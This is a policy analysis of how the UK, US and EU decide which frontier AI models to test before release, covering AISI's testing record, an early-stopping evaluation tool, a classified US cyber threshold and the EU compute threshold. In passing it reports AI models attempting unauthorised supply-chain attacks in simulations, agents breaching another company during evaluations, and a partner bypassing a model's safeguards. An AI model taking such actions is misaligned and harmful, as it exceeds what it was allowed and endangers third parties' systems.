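In its posts, the institute names only a few models that it tested before release. The table below lists them. It also includes later tests whose timing is less clear, because they show where the institute has directed its most expensive work.

| Year | Developer | Model | Published test | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Joint UK–US evaluation, November | Yes |
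| 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | Joint UK–US evaluation, December | Yes |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Alignment tests on a pre-release version, November | Yes |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber evaluation, April | Yes, while Anthropic was withholding it from the public |
| 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Cyber evaluation, spring | Unclear |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Cyber tests with classifiers disabled, July | Unclear |
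| 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber tests with classifiers disabled, July | Unclear |
| 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated supply-chain attacks, September | Unclear |

Alignment tests check whether a model pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. The institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. The institute published this finding on 28 September, 25 days after the model's release, but the publication date doesn't show whether testing began before the release. AISI dates its Mythos Preview evaluation to 13 April.

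The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share testing work, and their joint tests that year are the clearest examples of two governments doing so. Joint testing can save a developer from preparing the same model twice, and it lets each institute use the other's specialists. The first model they named was an upgrade of an existing product, so they did not limit themselves to entirely new models.

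All the models in the table come from Anthropic or OpenAI. The list fits the criteria reasonably well, because both companies were developing some of the most advanced systems of the time, but it fits just as well with the simpler explanation that the institute tested the models it was given. Anthropic and OpenAI were also the first to sign agreements with the American institute and have worked with UK AISI for years. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing of an advanced model that the institute wanted but could not get, or a less risky one that it could have tested but turned down. The institute has not published a list of either.

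The institute tested Mythos Preview at once even though hardly anyone could use it, so of the institute's two proxies, capability evidently mattered more than accessibility in this case. That was sensible, since a developer can widen access to a model later and competitors may soon match its abilities. High accessibility should move open-weight models up the list, but the table has none. The institute has compared the cyber skills of Chinese open-weight models with those of closed ones, but only after their release.

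Google DeepMind's absence from the table more likely reflects gaps in publication. The New York Times names Gemini among the models in which the institute has found safety gaps, and the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, so it has tested Google's models at some stage. The posts do not identify a Gemini model that it tested before release. In May 2026, Microsoft announced a collaboration with the institute that includes evaluating high-risk capabilities, but the institute has not named any models.

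The table undercounts the institute's work even for the companies it includes. The AI Security Institute had conducted "several pre-deployment tests" by October 2024, a month before it published the first one that named a model. It shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Developers' system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests, may also record government tests that do not appear on the institute's blog. The institute may therefore have tested models from developers missing from the table.

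A model's inclusion in the table also doesn't mean that the institute tested it fully. For example, the published cyber evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 don't establish how closely the institute looked at biological risks. The table doesn't include the total number of models the institute wanted to test, so the four confirmed cases could be most of them or a small fraction.

The American record is even less complete, and CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations adds little to it. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Some results have come out since then, including a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which UK AISI published in July. But if the reports are correct, outsiders will find it even harder to learn which American models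 CAISI tested before release.

### Getting more from the same resources

Evaluators can test more models by stopping each test once it has produced a reliable answer. They usually decide in advance how many times to repeat every question or task, but some results become clear after a few repetitions, while others remain uncertain when the budget runs out. In August 2026 UK AISI released optstop, a free tool that monitors results during an evaluation and ends the parts where further runs would add little.

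Optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true success rate given the results so far. The interval shrinks as results accumulate, and the evaluator chooses before the test begins how narrow it must be for testing to stop. With a threshold of 0.05, for instance, testing stops when the interval is less than five percentage points wide, so the estimate is accurate to about 2.5 points either way. By default, optstop uses 97% intervals.

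It applies this rule both to single questions, which it can stop repeating once the result is clear, and to whole groups of questions, which it can stop once it has a precise estimate of the tested model's performance on them. For a group, a statistical model combines the results from different questions while allowing some to be harder than others. If an interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, a second rule ends that part of the test, because more runs would barely narrow it. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

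A simple calculation shows why the number of runs needed varies so much. Suppose that each run is an independent pass or fail. If *p* is the success rate and *h* is the margin of error on either side, the number of runs needed for a 97% interval is roughly

*n* = 2.17² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*²

Estimating a model's success rate with a margin of 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,880 runs if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 360 if it succeeds 5% of the time. If an evaluator plans 2,000 runs for each model, most of the second model's runs are unnecessary. The real tool uses a more elaborate statistical model and can stop under its second rule, so its numbers differ from these.

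Evaluators need to be more cautious about stopping a test early when successes are rare. A model that can carry out a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row and a 37% chance of failing a hundred times in a row. An evaluator who stopped early might conclude that it cannot do the task, although an attacker could keep trying. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the threshold. With a threshold of five percentage points, the actual interval has to be narrower than one point before the test can stop because the estimate is precise enough.

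Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings. He used three kinds of score (pass or fail, marks on a scale, and continuous scores) and chose models and tasks that would produce low, middling and high results for each. Almost every setting had 200 questions, each run ten times, for a total of 2,000 planned runs. He completed all the runs and used optstop to record where it would have stopped, so he could compare the shortened test with the full one on the same data.

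The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and 81% on average. Scores from the shortened tests differed from those of the full tests by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Savings were largest for continuous scores, because each result carries more information than a pass or a fail. They were generally smaller for middling scores than for very low or very high ones, as expected from the formula above.

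These results are good evidence that optstop can shorten ordinary benchmarks without changing their conclusions, but weaker evidence about the tests that cost governments most. Pilditch used public sets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing tasks rather than long cyberattacks. The lowest success rate, about 5%, was too high to trigger the safeguard for rare successes, which he checked separately. Each question was also repeated ten times, which left many repetitions to cut. An institute that can afford only three attempts at an expensive agent task has fewer to cut, though each one it skips saves more.

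Other methods save effort by asking fewer questions. Pilditch cites research that chose the most informative questions for each model, which cut the number asked by up to 90%. Such methods usually need questions whose difficulty is already known from earlier tests, and a new test for a dangerous capability may have none. The optstop tool keeps every question available but may end a group before asking all of its questions.

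Cheaper computing would let an institute test more models or give each agent longer attempts. UK AISI's findings on token limits suggest that longer attempts would often be the better use. But the savings would not pay for many more specialists. In IFP's budget for a fully funded CAISI, cutting computing costs by 80% would free around $4.5 million a year, enough for about 13 technical staff. Tools that reduce the time people spend on each test could matter more. In October 2026 UK AISI released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and find the parts that need a closer look. It should help them read agents' records faster, but the institute still needs biologists to judge laboratory protocols and volunteers for human studies.

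## The classified cyber-capability threshold in the United States

President Trump created the American scheme for "covered frontier models" in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The scheme directly measures one dangerous ability, hacking, whereas UK AISI uses proxies such as training compute to estimate which models might be dangerous.

### What the order provides

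Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to set up the scheme. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. These three shared the lead but had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and several White House officials.

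Their first task was to build a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. They can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see their own results. The Director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, or both. Commentators generally assume that the Director at least decides individual cases.

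A compute threshold can be applied using one figure from the developer, but nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold without testing it. Under the American scheme, the government therefore still has to screen models to determine which ones need a longer review, and it can do this only if it has access to them.

That access depends on a voluntary framework, which the agencies had to design with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. Tillipman (2026) notes in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the Director doesn't have to wait for such a request. But the NSA can hardly test a model before release unless the developer provides it.

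If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends with the first release to those partners, which may come well before the public launch. The order sets no deadline for wider release, so restricted access could in theory last indefinitely, as Just Security observed in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*.

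An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Trump signed the shorter version twelve days later, according to Tillipman. The administration had also reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

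The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or list qualifications. Covered status could also bring a developer business, because a separate section directs CISA to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

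Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. The clause does not affect any powers officials have under other laws, and within ten days the Commerce Department had used one of those powers.

### What CAISI still does

The order does not mention CAISI, which has a formal part in the scheme only through NIST's consulting role. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, reports emerged about a week after the signing that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued its testing out of public view.

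CAISI's access agreements, as publicly described, are not limited to cyber capabilities or to models above the threshold, so CAISI can still test a model that the NSA would not designate. In March it agreed to help evaluate models for USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out AI systems. But CAISI doesn't decide which models the framework covers, and outsiders don't know whether its staff run the classified tests or take part in the 30-day reviews. A developer might have to give the same model to CAISI under an access agreement and to other officials under the framework.

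There is a good case for giving the NSA the decision, because the order sets out to measure hacking skill and the agency studies how foreign states attack computer networks. Much of what it knows is also classified. Tillipman accepts that the NSA is well placed to assess the threat, but doubts that it should run a standard that may affect which models companies can sell to the government. CAISI already had the staff relationships and testing experience. She saw its shortage of money and legal backing as a reason for Congress to strengthen it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led framework, told Nolan that a civilian agency could be "seen and questioned".

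### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. According to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the official acknowledged that the tests and the threshold were classified but the framework was not, and added that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

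The next day, the White House presented the text at its meeting with the leading developers, which Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. By September, participants were essentially relying on memory and still had no clear answer on how to start a review or who would carry it out, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

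Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from leaks. *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The sources also said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

This definition doesn't match the order very well. The order's test depends only on cyber capability, whether or not a developer publishes the weights. The framework leaves out open models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. But the framework may cover more kinds of risk, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which the order's tests do not measure. The classified threshold may settle these questions, but at least some of the companies didn't know the answers. One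 source described the definition as little more than the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

That may be enough for OpenAI, which is in regular contact with officials, but a company that never saw the document has less information. Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that people in the industry worried that firms without a briefing would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems anyway. Secrecy is therefore most likely to make the government miss a model when it comes from a small developer that has unexpectedly caught up.

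Protect Democracy, a nonprofit critical of the administration's use of executive power, sued in September to obtain the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the nonprofit's request, which also covered the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none.

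The government withheld those records, but its index gives some details about them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release.

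Those messages are the best public evidence that the scheme is in use. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, so the joint choice of partners probably works mainly by a developer submitting some of its customers for approval. The earliest message predates the finished framework by five weeks, so officials were treating at least one model as covered before they had finished writing the rules, unless the index applied the label in hindsight. That message is dated one day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, though the index doesn't name the model.

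The White House official had called the framework unclassified in August, but the government refused to release it, relying partly on Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects classified information. Officials may have classified the framework since August, or they may be claiming more protection than it has. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds. The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and the framework was still secret in early November.

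### How June 2026 changed "voluntary"

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

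Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let the department send a company an "is informed" letter imposing a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The regulations apply more clearly to model weights than to a chatbot, because a customer who sends questions to Anthropic's servers never receives the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online services. The government could argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, such as information needed for a cyberattack. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers.

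Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that gave users a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before the release and that they also existed in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Even if the classified threshold had been ready, it could not have settled the dispute, which was about safeguards, because the threshold measures capability.

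Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. According to Forlini, the government first worked with the company to strengthen their security.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed, and the company released the model to everyone the next day. Google announced on 21 July that it too had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

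Officials imposed both restrictions while the agencies were still designing the procedure in section 3. The order's text had not changed, but developers had now seen Commerce take a competitor's models off the market in a single evening, which changed their view of what might happen if they refused a request. This may have influenced OpenAI's cooperation two weeks later, but the company had already promised the government early access within days of the signing, before anyone had used export controls.

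### The dispute over licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together create a licensing system, though none does so alone. The government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. The think tank points to the administration's long fight with Anthropic, including the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and fears that officials could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

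*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion, describing the scheme as involuntary licensing in which nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks carried by PYMNTS.

Tillipman expects the pressure to come from government contracts instead. An agency that wants to buy an AI system usually can't assess its cyber capabilities, so it will prefer a supplier whose model has been through the government's process. This gives participating developers an advantage at first, and participation may later become a condition of bidding. She cites FedRAMP, the federal process for authorizing cloud services, which began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and was eventually written into law.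 A developer with no government contracts could face the same demand from a contractor that builds the developer's model into a product. This argument doesn't depend on another use of export controls, but it is a forecast, and the examples she gives took years to develop.

Just Security adds that large developers may be content with the arrangement. The order names only AI developers as the agencies' partners in designing the framework, and the companies that help write it can also decide, with officials, who gets the most capable models first. Smaller competitors would then have to qualify as trusted partners without knowing the criteria.

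The word "licensing" fits the summer of 2026 better than the scheme as a whole. The government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a launch by 13 days. The messages to AI companies show that it was still approving early users in mid-September, but deciding who gets a model first is a weaker power than forbidding its release. In late September, Trump and six companies agreed to another voluntary arrangement, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

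A licensing law would normally give developers published criteria and a way to appeal, but the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Some critics would therefore accept an explicit power to stop a release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a government power to block dangerous models days before the Commerce Department used one against his company, though he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions.

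The secrecy also affects other governments. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question matters to UK AISI, which lost access in September.

### Who defends the threshold, and the secrecy

Defenders of the threshold can argue that it measures something close to the danger itself. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says a government test of when a model has become dangerous is a firmer basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order. The federal government previously relied on compute thresholds, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *New AI Executive Order*. If a developer trains a dangerous model with less compute than officials expected, a direct test might still catch it.

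The order's defenders include the companies it affects. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Both had an interest in a voluntary scheme whose terms they could help write, so their praise is weak evidence that it works. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says early review may help agencies find vulnerabilities and likely forms of abuse sooner. It also warns that voluntary participation could leave gaps, and that a federal collection of sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers.

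The scheme's critics mostly accept that the tests should be secret. Developers could prepare their models for published tests, and attackers could learn from the tests. Tillipman considers confidential testing defensible for these reasons, but she objects to extending the secrecy to the standard, the designation and any means of challenging it.

Publishing the threshold would carry some risk, because a developer could tune a model to score just below it. But the framework also covers procedures, such as how to request a review, how long it takes and who gets access, and officials could explain most of these without revealing test questions. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework and accepted that he might have to withhold some parts. The signatories ranged from the free-market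 group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. The White House has given no public explanation that would justify withholding all seven pages from companies that might want to take part.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

The Federation of American Scientists makes a narrower objection in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It reads the order as letting the Director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the tests are flawed, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice.

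If the NSA mistakenly designates a model that isn't especially dangerous, the developer loses up to 30 days and will probably complain. If the tests miss a dangerous model, its developer has no reason to object, and outsiders may learn of the mistake only after an attack. An independent check is therefore most valuable for models the NSA decides not to designate.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the Federally Funded Research and Development Centers, nonprofit organisations that do long-term technical work for government sponsors. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on money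 from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services under FedRAMP.

Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a power company, for instance, could find out whether it qualified without first persuading a developer or an official.

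The assessors would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. They work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold is wrong. They could still catch technical mistakes, such as a test that gives a model too few attempts. Outsiders still could not check the result, because the benchmark would stay classified. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but thinks existing contracts and facilities would keep both manageable.

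Tillipman proposes a larger change, in which CAISI would publish a common method and accredit assessors, and the NSA would supply classified threat details in a confidential annex. Developers and courts could then see what the label means. The Federation's plan would not change who makes the decision, but it is easier to adopt because it works within the order and uses organisations that already have government contracts. Tillipman's plan would require a larger and better-funded CAISI.

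### What a cyber threshold leaves out

A threshold set to catch the models best at hacking could easily exclude a model that officials have good reason to examine for its biological knowledge. In Meta's own tests, for example, Muse Spark 1.1 was far behind GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks but about equal to it in practical virology. The leaked wording about national security risks might still include such a model, but only if officials read the phrase broadly and the developer volunteers. Otherwise the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements, which may not include Meta.

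Cyber tests also reveal more about what a model can do than about what it tends to do without being asked. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test needs hacking skill, so the classified benchmark may well flag the model behind it. But a high score would not show how often the model exceeds its instructions, which could differ greatly between two models with the same score.

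Several of the hacking incidents of 2026 happened before the models involved were released. OpenAI traced its agents' breach of the AI company Hugging Face to evaluations of an unreleased model in early May, Nolan reports. The order lets a developer ask about a model that is still under development, but it counts the 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners. A company that intends to keep a model for its own use has no date to count from. The framework presented in August also lacked a process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios.

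The framework excludes open models, including those from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which would probably not have submitted their models anyway. An American company whose model has dangerous hacking skills can give the government up to 30 days of access if customers will use the model through the company's servers. Oddly, the framework apparently offers no review if the company plans to publish the weights.

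## The EU compute threshold and how models are designated

The NSA has to test a model to find out whether it is a covered frontier model, but under EU law a developer can usually tell before training begins whether its model will be presumed to have systemic risk, because the presumption depends on training compute. Providers of these models have extra safety duties. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based.

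### Which models the law covers

Only general-purpose models can belong to the class. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or predicting the weather. A specialised biology model would presumably fall outside the class for the same reason, even if it were dangerous.

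According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model currently belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what has been recorded in the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

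The most advanced models keep improving, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the European Commission changes it, which it must do when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would use a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole text, and it could add benchmarks in the same way. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

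In principle, a model trained with less compute would also belong to the class if it matched the most advanced models. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that it doesn't expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or carry out the extra safety duties unless it has designated their model.

The threshold was meant to capture a small group. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" were then developing models with systemic risk. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), ran a pool of outside experts who studied compute thresholds and other ways to categorise models. Their work informed the guidelines.

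Unlike the White House framework, the EU rule covers open-weight models. A provider that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some paperwork unless the model has systemic risk. The law also applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU.

### Estimating training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

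*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

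6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well above the line. It is also close to a real one, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for which the research group Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer instead trains a model with 100 billion parameters on the same data, the result is

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 10% below the line. Using 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would take the smaller model over it.

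The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. For the smaller model, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider could therefore conclude in good faith that its model is below the threshold when it is above it.

The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their developers have to count the operations in each training pass instead. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion of them for each token would need only about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to process 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold even though the model is ten times the size of the smaller model above.

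Providers can also base the estimate on their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed achieved. One example in the guidelines uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes it averages 50% of that speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

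### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what this includes and leaves out:

| Computing used for | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including data the provider discards | Yes |
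| Training any existing weights that the provider merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a "parent" model that teaches this one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Safety evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research that helps only by teaching the developer's staff something | No |

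Synthetic data, meaning text written by models rather than people, can push a model over the threshold if it is already close. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model has it generate new training text, keeps the best tenth and trains on that. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the parameters aren't adjusted afterwards. The compute used to generate the discarded text also counts, so the model would cross the threshold after generating just under 4 trillion tokens.

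The exclusion of parent models, by contrast, could let a developer use distillation to pass much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that stays below 10^25 FLOP. In distillation, the large model is used to teach the smaller one, which can become much more capable than expected from its own training compute. The smaller model's total includes the compute used to generate any private training data, but not the far larger amount used to train its parent.

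### Notifying the Commission

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or it learns that the model will meet it. Companies reserve computing capacity before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring the total, even after release, because further training adds to it.

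The provider must report its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it arrived at the number. If the provider complies, the AI Office should learn of a model months before launch.

A provider that fails to notify the Commission can be fined, and the Commission may designate the model once it finds out. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider gains no legal advantage by staying silent. But it may still avoid scrutiny until the Commission learns of the model, and outsiders often cannot estimate compute well enough to prove that a model is above the threshold.

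### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The most direct way is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The European Commission also strongly advises including other relevant details, such as the model's design, training data and the tools it is likely to use.

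The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider is more likely to succeed with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than with one at ten times that level, though good benchmark scores could still defeat its argument.

Safeguards don't help a provider get its model out of the systemic-risk class. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards to keep its systemic risks acceptable still presents those risks, though the provider can count the safeguards towards its duty to reduce them. This is a sensible rule for choosing what to examine, since users often find ways around safeguards. Without the rule, a developer could avoid scrutiny of its safeguards by claiming that they worked.

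Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision, for example after learning that the original information was misleading.

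Rebuttals may become more common as the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold. A developer that trains a model just above 10^25 FLOP may be far behind the leaders and have a good case that its model doesn't belong in the class. The Commission would then have to judge each model's capabilities individually, which the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

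### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, but the Commission makes the decision.

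When designating a model, the European Commission has to take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, as listed in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The annex also covers the kinds of input and output a model handles and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously it can act, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which could matter for a smaller model that works well as an agent.

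The remaining criteria concern reach. The Commission considers how many registered end users a model has, and the annex presumes a high impact on the EU market when the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A widely used model could therefore be a candidate for designation even if it was noticeably less capable than the leading models. UK AISI considers accessibility for a similar reason, but the Act sets a numerical threshold.

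Annex XIII sets no weights or minimum scores, so the Commission has a lot of freedom in applying it. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can still be designated, and its developer cannot reliably predict whether it will be. The developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. Six months after designation, it can request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

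The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026. Designation is harder for the AI Office than applying the compute rule because providers don't have to announce models below the threshold. Officials or the panel have to notice such a model themselves and gather evidence about it, and they often can do so only after its release. Designation is therefore more useful for bringing a model under continuing supervision than for testing it before launch.

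### New versions and modified models

The Commission treats everything that a provider builds from the same large initial training run as one model, even if the provider fine-tunes it several times and sells each version under a new name. The provider does not have to repeat the classification for each version, but it has to keep assessing the risks as the model changes.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The European Commission acknowledges that this transition period can also apply to a new release if the company built it from an older model. The public often can't tell when this is the case, because companies rarely disclose which training run a new product comes from.

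A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

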